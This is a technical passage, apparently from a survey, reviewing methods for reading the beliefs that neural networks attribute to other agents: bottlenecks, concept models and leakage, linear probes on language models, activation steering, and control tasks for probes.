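They then charged the network for putting information into the list, a technique called an information bottleneck. Each entry became a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network drew a random value from the curve whenever it needed the entry. The added penalty was

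L = β × D_KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the set of curves that the network produces for this agent, p is a standard set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. For a single entry it works out as

D_KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An entry's penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the entry is then the same random noise for every agent and carries no information. An entry with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01, so by the end this entry would add 0.023 to the total penalty. It is worth including only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

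Under this pressure, four of the eight entries became pure noise. Two others separated the three kinds of agent in the population: blind agents, sighted agents without memory, and sighted agents with memory. The last two showed which object the agent preferred, except for blind agents, where they stayed at noise. This is correct, because a blind agent's movements do not reveal its preference.

The sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters that the researchers had not labelled or known about. To find the difference, the researchers gave ToMnet the centre of each cluster and compared the moves it predicted. Agents in one cluster explored the maze anticlockwise and those in the other clockwise. These are the two classic ways to explore a maze without memory, following the wall on the right or the wall on the left, and each agent had settled on one during training.

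The same technique worked on agents with different fields of view. The character list clearly separated blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 window, but it barely distinguished agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 windows, perhaps because they behave so similarly. An agent's field of view is useful to know because it affects which false beliefs the agent will form. But it is a lasting trait, and the list does not show what the agent believes at a given moment. A person also still has to work out what each entry means.

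### Aligning a network with named concepts

Concept methods fix each concept's meaning before training. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, tried one on recordings of people doing a search-and-rescue task in Minecraft. Each participant had ten minutes to find and treat 34 victims in a damaged building. The experimenters told only some participants that a beep meant a victim was nearby, and only some that critically injured victims took longer to treat but earned more points.

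The observer model had three parts. Hand-written rules kept track of the participant's beliefs, as a probability for every type of block at every place on the map. Whatever the participant saw got a probability of 1, which then faded at each step, about every half second, by the rule

b → (b + 0.01) / (1 + 0.01K)

where K is the number of block types. Places that the participant had not looked at for a while thus drifted back towards complete uncertainty. A neural network used these beliefs to predict which victim or doorway the participant was heading for, and a path-finding algorithm turned the destination into moves. The beliefs are readable because the researchers decided in advance how people see and forget. They scored the model on its predicted destinations, so the results do not show whether the participants really held these beliefs.

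The learned part was the network that predicted destinations, and the researchers made it readable with concept whitening. In one layer, this technique removes the correlations between activations and gives them all the same variance. It then rotates the result so that each named concept has an axis of its own:

ẑ = QᵀW(z − μ)

Here z is the vector of activations, μ its average, W the matrix that removes the correlations and Q the rotation. Training alternates between improving the predictions and adjusting Q so that examples of a concept get high values on its axis. Of the ten concepts, three described what was in view, four marked stretches of the mission clock and three recorded what the experimenters had told the participant. The last three come closest to describing what somebody knows.

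| Concepts with their own axis | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, starting from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary network) | 73.0% | |
| what is in view | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| view and clock | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| view, clock and what the participant was told | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Oguntola and colleagues conclude that making a network interpretable can improve its predictions if the concepts are well chosen. The table supports that condition, since a poorly chosen set made predictions worse by up to 32 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from extra labels, because the best version was trained on records of what each participant had been told and the ordinary network was not. The test set was also small, at a fifth of 75 recordings.

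The concept axes contained much information about the predictions. A simple decision tree that received only the concept values could tell with 93% accuracy whether the network would predict a critical victim, another victim or an opening. But the network also had connections from its early layers to its late ones that bypassed the whitened layer, so it could have used information that none of the concepts showed.

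### Forcing decisions through the concepts

A concept bottleneck removes such detours. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence. An encoder g turns the input x into predicted concepts, and a second function f sees only those:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and used it for tasks such as grading arthritis from scans. The network must first estimate features such as the spacing of the knee joint. If a doctor corrects an estimate, the grade changes accordingly.

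Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built agents of this kind for games with several players. In one game, two agents cook tomato soup together. Each agent estimates where its teammate is, which way it is facing and what it is carrying, along with facts about itself and the kitchen, and chooses its action from these estimates alone. Training minimises

L = L_RL + λL_C

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning penalty and L_C the error in the concepts, measured against the true state of the game. The acting agent is here also the observer model of its teammate. Its concepts describe the teammate's visible state and not the teammate's beliefs, but the design allows a test that ToMnet's belief output does not, because overwriting an estimate can change what the agent does.

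Grupen ran this test in a kitchen with two sets of equipment. One trained pair of agents had divided the work, with one fetching tomatoes and the other carrying dishes. When he overwrote everything that each agent estimated about its teammate, their reward collapsed. Another pair, which worked independently on opposite sides of the room, did as well as before when he made the same change. In the cooperating pair, only the estimate of which way the teammate was facing mattered. A strange value could have confused the agents regardless of its meaning, so he also substituted directions that they had often estimated before, and their performance still fell. Agents that he trained without the concept of the teammate's direction came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

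The bottleneck didn't reduce reward as long as λ was 0.5 or less. Above 0.75 the agents did worse, and at 5 or more they got no reward in any kitchen but the easiest, because they learned the concepts instead of learning to cook.

*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to beliefs about beliefs. In its game, two "good" agents have information about which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary has to work it out from their movements. Each agent has outputs for its own beliefs, such as which landmark is the target, and can also have outputs for what the other agents believe. The labels for these additional outputs are the other agents' own belief outputs. They are better labels than ToMnet had, because each agent chooses its actions partly from its belief output.

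The researchers gave agents a bonus, on top of the task reward, for accurately predicting one another's beliefs. When the good agents received this bonus, their average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When the adversary received it instead, its reward rose to −14.01 and the good agents' fell to 1.64. In some episodes the good agents swapped landmarks, a new behaviour that could mislead an adversary watching them. In these preliminary results from one simple game, the bonus helped the agents that received it, but a higher reward does not establish that the attributed beliefs were accurate or that the agents acted on them.

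Intentions are easier to label than beliefs. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what a partner was about to do in the cooking game Overcooked, using 44 concepts such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game supplies the labels because intentions like these usually lead to actions it can record, whereas a belief may never show in an action.

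Ni and colleagues wanted a system that could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without practice. They grouped a pool of training partners by strategy. For each group, they trained one specialist to cooperate with it and one network to predict its intentions. They also trained a general network to predict intentions across all the groups. During a game, the system sums the Kullback-Leibler divergences between each group network's predicted intentions and the general network's, then uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. The system equalled or beat a single agent trained on the whole pool in six of seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not.

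Ni and colleagues also tried sets of 11 and 6 concepts, and the average scores were similar, though the finer sets did somewhat better. A good score is weak evidence that the system has the partner's detailed intentions right, because much vaguer descriptions are nearly as useful for choosing a specialist.

### What else a bottleneck can carry

All this assumes that each number in the bottleneck represents only the belief it is labelled with. Suppose the output for "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is 0.91 whenever she is in a hurry and 0.94 whenever she is not. Anyone inspecting the model would take both values to mean that she thinks the marble is in the basket. The output is accurate about her belief, but it also encodes whether she is in a hurry, and the later layers can use that to predict how fast she will walk.

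Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept Ĉ leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept and Y is what the model has to predict. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to recognise men in pictures uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. Leakage of this kind does not lower the model's accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

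Shuffling the concept labels among the images can reveal whether a model passes on more information than the labels name. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment that retrained several image classifiers this way. Because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, a model that passed on only what they name should have done no better than chance. Two models whose bottlenecks allow only yes-or-no values did stay at or near chance, but a model that passed on continuous values remained almost as accurate as it had been with the correct labels.

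*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts and nothing else:

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_best, 0)

Any surplus over the limit must come from information outside the concepts. The measure misses leakage in a model that makes enough other mistakes to stay below the limit. The same paper points out that correcting the concepts by hand can make a leaky model less accurate, because the correction removes the leaked information along with the error.

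Grupen used this effect to test his agents. In a game where players clean a river so that apples will grow, he replaced all of the agents' estimates with the true values at every step. Their reward fell slightly, so there was probably some leakage, but he takes the small drop as a sign that the agents mostly encode what the labels describe. That is reasonable, although the test may understate the leakage. His agents saw only a 5-by-5 window, so the true values also gave them information they could not have had, and its benefit could have hidden part of the loss.

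The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of unrounded probabilities, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised information bottleneck. In Sally's case, rounding would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.94. But rounding a belief to yes or no also discards how sure someone is, which affects what they do. A student who is 95% sure of finding the Mexican truck will walk further for it than one who is 55% sure, but a yes-or-no output would be the same for both. Rounding to the nearest tenth would keep that difference, but the eleven possible values could still carry hidden information.

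Another remedy is to stop the reward from altering the part of the network that estimates concepts. Grupen compared his agents with a version trained this way, and the two earned about the same reward. His agents therefore did not succeed by distorting the concepts to suit the task. But the later layers in this version still received unrounded numbers and could learn to exploit any information in them.

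Oguntola and colleagues, in their work on beliefs about beliefs, also kept the reward away from the agents' estimates of the world, and they dealt with the cause of leakage as well. A network has a motive to smuggle information through its concepts when the concepts leave out something the task requires. They therefore gave each agent a second, unlabelled list of numbers, the residual, for everything else it needed. To stop the agent from copying its beliefs into the residual and ignoring the labelled outputs, they penalised an estimate of the mutual information between beliefs B and residual Z:

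I(B; Z) = D_KL(P(B, Z) ‖ P(B) P(Z))

This is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In that case, an agent whose action requires a belief has to get it from the labelled output. But the penalty does not force the agent to use its beliefs. If it can act using the residual alone, it may report its beliefs accurately without acting on them. Overwriting the beliefs and checking whether the agent's actions change, as Grupen did in the kitchen, would show whether it uses them.

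## Reading attributed beliefs with linear probes

Most observer models have no bottleneck and no output for beliefs, and retraining a large language model to add either takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead train a probe on the finished model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, then used the probes' weights to change the models' answers.

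### One story, four labelled examples

One of their stories is about Noor, a barista. A customer asks for oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Each version is followed by one of two statements: that the pitcher contains almond milk, or that it contains oat milk.

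Zhu and colleagues label each statement as true or false from two points of view, that of the protagonist, Noor, and that of an all-knowing reader, whom they call the oracle.

| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

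If Noor always saw the swap, the two labels would be identical, and nobody could tell a probe for her beliefs from a probe for the facts. With all four rows in the data, a probe that reads only the facts is 50% accurate on Noor's beliefs, because it is right when she sees the swap and wrong when she misses it.

Noor's label also depends on both which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. Neither fact predicts the label alone, because a statement about almond milk is true for her in half the cases, and so is a statement that follows the version where she misses the swap. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so if a head carried these two facts as separate numbers, the fitted probe would do no better than guessing. If the probe can read Noor's belief from a head, that head must therefore already combine the two facts. The combination could still be a by-product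 that the model never uses, since networks mix facts in many ways.

### Fitting the probes

The model reads a story followed by one statement, with no question about whether the statement is true. The researchers save the output of every attention head at the last token. Their main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each example yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

For each head they fit one probe to Noor's label and another to the oracle's. Both are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted total into a probability:

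ŷ = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the head's output, w the learned weights and b a learned constant. A total of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

over the N examples, where y is 1 if the statement is true for the agent in question and 0 if it is not. When the right label is 1, a prediction of 0.88 adds 0.13 to the sum and a prediction of 0.12 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes are costly.

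A probe of this kind assigns a probability to a statement that somebody has supplied. To find out which milk, according to the model, Noor expects in the pitcher, a researcher has to run the story once with each statement and compare the two probabilities. The probe cannot detect a belief that the model attributes to Noor if nobody thought to write it down.

In the four-way version, a single probe predicts both labels at once. It computes a total z for each of the four combinations and turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1:

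ŷ_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

One of the four combinations, the last row of Noor's table, is "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". Its weights give the direction in which a head's activations move when a statement expresses a false belief. Zhu and colleagues later used that direction for steering.

### What the probes found in Mistral-7B

Probes on many heads could classify whether a statement was actually true. These heads are in nearly all layers except the first few, and the best are in the middle. For the protagonist's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy on held-out stories. The best score among a thousand heads on one set of stories is partly due to luck, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data and got slightly lower averages.

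| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the best head | Guessing | Layers of the ten best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the statement is true for the oracle | 97.8% | 50% | 13 to 15 |
| whether it is true for the protagonist | 78.3% | 50% | 10 |
| both at once | 79.0% | 25% | 12 to 16 |

The probe on the best protagonist head classified 80.7% of statements correctly when the character saw the change and 76.2% when the character missed it. A probe that tracked the facts would have scored close to 100% and 0%, so this one tracked something other than the facts.

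The two-way protagonist probe is better evidence than the four-way probe that Mistral represents what Noor believes, even though the four-way probe beats chance by more. Each of the four combinations corresponds to one answer to "is the statement true?" and one answer to "did the character see the change?", so a linear four-way probe can tell them all apart by reading a head that carries those two facts separately and nothing about belief.

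Zhu and colleagues also measured which words of a story most affect a head's activations along the false-belief direction. The most influential words described what the character wants and first does, the event that changes the situation, and whether the character notices it. These parts of the story are relevant to the character's belief, but a head could also pick up the two separate facts from them.

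The same heads tended to be informative on ToMi, a set of much more mechanical stories in which, for example, Owen moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope after Evelyn has left the cellar. Across heads, four-way accuracy on the two sets of stories correlated at 0.86, but the probe directions were only moderately similar.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks (one hidden layer of 256 units), accuracy rose. They conclude that some heads may represent beliefs in a more complicated form. But a network of that size can combine the two facts about Noor by itself, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model than a linear probe's accuracy.

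The labels come from the logic of the story, not from Mistral's behaviour. If Noor missed the swap, she should believe the pitcher holds oat milk, so that is the label even if Mistral attributes a different belief to her. When asked directly what such a character believes, Mistral answered correctly in only 33% of false-belief stories, while the best probe was right about 76% of the statements in such stories. The correct belief may be present in the activations but overridden by a stronger signal about the facts, or the probe may find the right answer in activations that Mistral does not use to represent anyone's belief. Either way, the probe's readout often differs from the belief that Mistral attributes when it answers. A probe fitted to correct labels is therefore poorly suited to detecting when a model has got someone's belief wrong, which is often the reason for probing it.

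### Steering the answers

To test whether the model uses what the probes read, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations while it answered questions. They used a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues had developed to make language models answer more truthfully. It takes the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to each one's output, at every token the model generates:

x(after) = x + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h)

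In this formula, x is the residual stream. P_h maps it into the head's smaller space, Att_h brings in information from earlier words, and Q_h maps the result back. θ_h is the direction given by the probe's weights, σ_h is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The added term is zero for heads outside the chosen 16.

Each question had two lettered options. One, for example, asked whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. Zhu and colleagues tested 100 stories in both versions on Mistral and on DeepSeek-7B, another chat model. They tried the protagonist direction, the reverse of the oracle direction, and the combined direction for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle", and compared them with random directions. In the table, "saw" and "missed" are the percentages of correct answers when the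 character saw or missed the change, and "both" is the percentage of stories answered correctly in both versions.

| Direction added | Mistral: saw | missed | both | DeepSeek: saw | missed | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| against the oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
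| combined | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The combined direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. The random direction had almost no effect on the model's answers, and neither did the protagonist direction, even though it is good for reading a character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal about the facts overpowers the protagonist direction.

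On DeepSeek, steering with the combined direction raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy by ten points. The share of stories that DeepSeek got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering had made the model more likely to give the answer that false-belief stories require, without making it better at telling when a character has a false belief.

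Steering can do this because it adds the same vector in every story, so the vector carries no information about whether Noor saw the swap. Suppose a model's log odds for the outdated belief over the up-to-date one are −1 when a character misses a change and −3 when the character sees it. The model gives the up-to-date belief both times. If steering adds 2 to both scores, they become 1 and −1, and both answers are right. In another story the scores might be −1 and −1.5. Adding 2 makes both positive, so the model gets the false-belief version right but the true-belief version wrong. Steering can therefore make both answers right only if the model already distinguished the two versions but favoured the up-to-date belief too strongly.

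The share of stories that Mistral answered correctly in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. A fixed vector could not have supplied the difference between the versions, so for many of these stories Mistral's activations already reflected what the character had seen, even though its answers did not show it.

### Which answers changed

Zhu and colleagues list every answer to these belief questions that the combined direction turned from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For Mistral, 33 false-belief answers became correct and none became wrong. In 13 of the 33, however, the original answer had already stated the right belief beside the wrong letter. In one story, a fox steals the eggs from Carlos's nest without his noticing. Before steering, Mistral chose the letter for "the fox has stolen them" but wrote beside it that Carlos believes the nest contains eggs. Three more of the original answers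 described the character as unaware of the change. In these 16 cases, nearly half of the gains, steering may only have matched the letter to a belief the model was already attributing.

Other cases look like a real change of attribution. In one, overnight cold wilts the flowers in Aiko's shop and she doesn't notice. Steering changed Mistral's answer from "she believes they have wilted" to "she believes they are fresh".

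Of the ten true-belief answers that Mistral lost, three were still correct but came in a format that the scoring program did not accept, among them the answer about Noor. The other seven attributed an outdated belief to the character. For example, Ravi watches a monkey eat the ripe mangoes on a branch, but the steered model answered that he believes the branch still has ripe mangoes. One would expect such errors if the direction partly encodes "the character did not see it", one of the two facts that are enough for the four-way probe.

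For DeepSeek, the list contains 59 changed answers, and 56 of them go from option b to option a. In most of these, option a was also the outdated belief, so it is hard to tell whether the letter or the belief drove the change. Fourteen changes separate the two. In eleven, DeepSeek moved to option a and away from the outdated belief, and in three it moved to the outdated belief, which was option b. A shift in preference for a letter explains the list better than a shift in attributed beliefs. The probes were not trained on lettered options, so the researchers could hardly have predicted this from the probes' accuracy. For Mistral, they checked that the push did no general damage. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 57.5% before the push and 57.7% after.

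Steering shows that a direction affects a model's answer, but not that it does so by way of a belief. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, is therefore too quick to take the effect of manipulating belief representations on theory-of-mind scores as confirmation that models actively use those representations. Steele and colleagues found a related problem in newer models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, when they swapped parts of the activations between inputs. Changing the part that held a character's belief about the colour also changed the model's answers about the real colour, with 89 to 95% of the effect carrying over.

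In the test closest to predicting behaviour, Zhu and colleagues added the combined direction they had found with statements about beliefs while the models predicted what the character would do next. Accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40% for Mistral and from 48% to 57% for DeepSeek. The share of stories answered correctly in both versions rose from 26% to 33% for Mistral and from 31% to 37% for DeepSeek. Random directions produced no such gains. So a direction that helps to read beliefs also influences predicted actions, though the effect is modest and the models again chose between lettered options. On a third task, inferring a belief from an observed action, the transferred direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 22% to 38% but lowered its true-belief accuracy by 18 points.

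### Probing models that watch videos

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the procedure to models that take video as well as text. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short captioned videos. Each shows a small grid with three rooms and two agents, drawn as triangles. In a typical video, the yellow agent watches the white agent enter the red room and then goes into the green room. While yellow is there, white leaves for the purple room. If yellow left its door open, it saw the move and should think white is in the purple room. If it shut the door, it should still think white is in the red room. Twelve people who each answered 100 of the questions got 99.8% of these pairs of cases right.

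The large commercial models failed. GPT-4o gave the right answer for every false-belief video but only 6% of the true-belief ones, so it nearly always answered as if yellow's door were shut.

The researchers probed two open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. They again fitted a logistic regression to each attention head, using 148 examples for training and validation. Many heads from the middle layers to the last, far more than in Mistral, separated correct from incorrect examples. In the best heads, the four combinations of labels formed distinct clusters.

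The way they built the false-belief examples offers a simpler explanation for this. For open-door stories, the correct and incorrect examples differed in the belief statement, as in Noor's story. For closed-door stories, the correct examples showed the video as yellow would see it, with everything beyond the door masked, and the incorrect ones showed the full video. A probe can tell the closed-door examples apart by detecting the masking, so it may have learned nothing about which belief the model attributes to yellow.

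Steering along the probes' directions changed the answers as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Door open | Door shut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

Before steering, LLaVA almost always named the same room whether the door was open or shut. After steering, it got both versions right in 22% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, but the reported figures imply that LLaVA got both wrong in under 7%. Steering therefore seems to have made its answers depend on the door in some cases. However, the figures for steered Qwen2-VL cannot all describe the same pairs. A model that is right in 60.4% of the open-door versions and 97.4% of the closed-door ones must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported share is 31.2%.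 This inconsistency is a reason for some caution about the LLaVA results too.

### Letting a second copy of the model read the activations

A linear probe can only predict the variable it was fitted to. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) instead uses a reader that can be asked questions in words. The researchers give a conversation to a language model and insert its activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, which has not been given the conversation. They then ask the second copy what one of the speakers believes, wants or intends. If it answers correctly, the inserted activations must have contained enough information to work out the answer.

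The conversations were negotiations over camping supplies and attempts at persuasion. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified the first negotiator's beliefs correctly in 24% of cases from layer 0, 25% from layer 2, 12% from layer 10 and 9% from layer 24. The base model scored 20%. For the persuader's beliefs, accuracy was 61% from layer 2 and 3% from layer 27. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar decline, and ordinary linear probes also pointed to the early layers. The researchers conclude that these models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

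This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results, which favoured the middle layers, but it may have a less interesting explanation. At layer 0 the model has barely begun to process the conversation, so passing its activations to a second copy is close to giving that copy the transcript. The copy is a complete language model and can work out the beliefs for itself. Late activations may score badly only because the copy cannot use them in that form.

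What the researchers call steering is also different from adding a vector. They train small extra sets of weights in the first copy's early layers, using conversations with known answers, to minimise

L = −log P(y′ | h, q)

where h is the inserted activation, q the question and y′ the correct answer. The second copy stays frozen, so the first has to learn to produce activations from which it can read the right mental state. This worked. Accuracy on the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%, and on the persuader's desires at layer 2 from 51% to 99%. But as with ToMnet's belief output, the result is a model trained to make mental states readable. It does not reveal what the original model attributed to anyone.

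The trained model wrote better replies in negotiations. Three graduate students scored replies from Llama-3-based models on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they reflected the other person's mental state. The average rose from 0.165 without training to 0.485 with it, while conventional fine-tuning of many more layers reached 0.310. Explicit phrases such as "you believe that" earned top marks under the scoring guide, so part of the improvement may be in wording, although the ratings for coherence and negotiating strategy also rose.

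### Other models

Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the probing on language models of several families and sizes. According to van Duijn and colleagues, belief representations became better and more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, but representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to changes in the prompt. Steele and colleagues report that, in the same work, probes could read the facts of the story from the earliest layers but the protagonist's beliefs only from intermediate layers. This fits the idea that a model has to compute a character's belief from the story. It also suggests that the early-layer results from *CoSToM* may reflect the method used to read the activations more than the model itself.

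Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 belief questions from BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. They then applied probes for 45 kinds of mental activity to the steered and unsteered activations. Readings for perceiving and valuing emotions went up, while those for questioning and for narrowing down to an answer went down. They infer that success on these tasks depends on emotional understanding rather than analysis. The evidence for this is weak, because BigToM questions have two options, so the steered model still did worse than random guessing, and the changes in the probe readings need not have caused the changes in the answers.

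Researchers can also find relevant heads by measuring how much they affect a model's answers, without decoding anything from them. *Mechanist* (2026) uses a statistical measure called Fisher information to rank heads in the Pythia models by how much they matter to performance on questions about beliefs, and then switches off the top-ranked heads. In Pythia-1B, between 2,000 and 143,000 steps of training, the effect of switching off these "belief heads" rose and fell with the model's ability to answer such questions. Similar heads also appeared in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo. This method shows that a head affects the answers, but researchers still have to find out what information the head carries.

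## Checking what a belief probe has measured

A probe that reads what is true in a story, regardless of what the character knows, would classify every statement correctly when the character's belief is true and incorrectly when it is false. It would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories. If four in five stories had true beliefs, it would score 80%, slightly more than the best belief probe on Mistral. The table gives the scores of three flawless probes, only one of which reads beliefs.

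| The probe reads | Half true-belief stories | Four in five | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the character believes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| what is true at the end | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| what was true at the start | 50% | 20% | 100% |

The check is to score the two kinds of story separately and average the results. If a probe recovers the facts with accuracy t, it is right about the character's belief in a share t of the true-belief cases and 1 − t of the false-belief cases, so its average is

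½ (t + (1 − t)) = ½

whatever the mix of stories and however well it reads the facts. The best belief probe on Mistral averaged 78%, so it passes this check, but it could still have picked up some other pattern peculiar to these stories.

### What random labels rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. They used probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They then calculated

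selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, and its slight advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, and real-task accuracy was still 97.2%. The nonlinear belief probes of Zhu and colleagues had 256 hidden units, so their advantage over linear probes needs the same check.

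Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

That explanation also exposes a weakness of the measure, because it means the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. Activations that make a word easy to recognise also help the probe memorise the word's random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

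A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples. No rule then connects a story with its label, so every probe should score at chance on stories it was not fitted to. A higher score would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as the same story appearing in both the training and test sets. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to any confound as well as their link to belief, so a probe can show selectivity without reading beliefs. On the set where four in five stories involve true beliefs, a probe that reads only the facts scores 80% with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones, a selectivity of 30 points.

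A control for this confound would shuffle the belief labels among the true statements and, separately, among the false ones. Four in five true statements would still have the label "true for the character". The fact-reading probe would score 80% again, so its selectivity would fall to zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different confound. Its probes predict whether transplanting a model's activations from one step of its written reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting the step's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. The average margin was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is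 guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Belief probes on twelve models

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added controls to belief probing and extended it to 12 models. Six were versions of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a chat model. The others were five base Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and a version of Pythia-6.9B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers used the stories from Zhu and colleagues, including the one about Noor and the oat milk. They read the residual stream at the last token instead of the separate attention heads. At each layer they fitted one linear probe to predict whether a statement is true for the protagonist and another to predict whether it is true for the all-knowing oracle.

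Probes for the facts soon approached 100% accuracy in every model and reached 95% even in Pythia-70M. Probes for the protagonist's belief did best from the middle layers on, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 did better because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the protagonist's belief by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. These two fine-tuned models matched or beat base models about twice their size, but fine-tuning made little difference at 70 billion parameters. Bortoletto and colleagues also report that the best accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size for base Llama-2 and linearly with model size for the chat versions. Each curve is based on only three models, which is too few to establish its shape.

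Probes on larger models have more weights to fit, because the residual stream has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B. The researchers tested whether this alone could explain the larger models' higher scores. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance in all the models. They also reduced the activations to their 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The probes generally kept most of their original accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on having thousands of weights.

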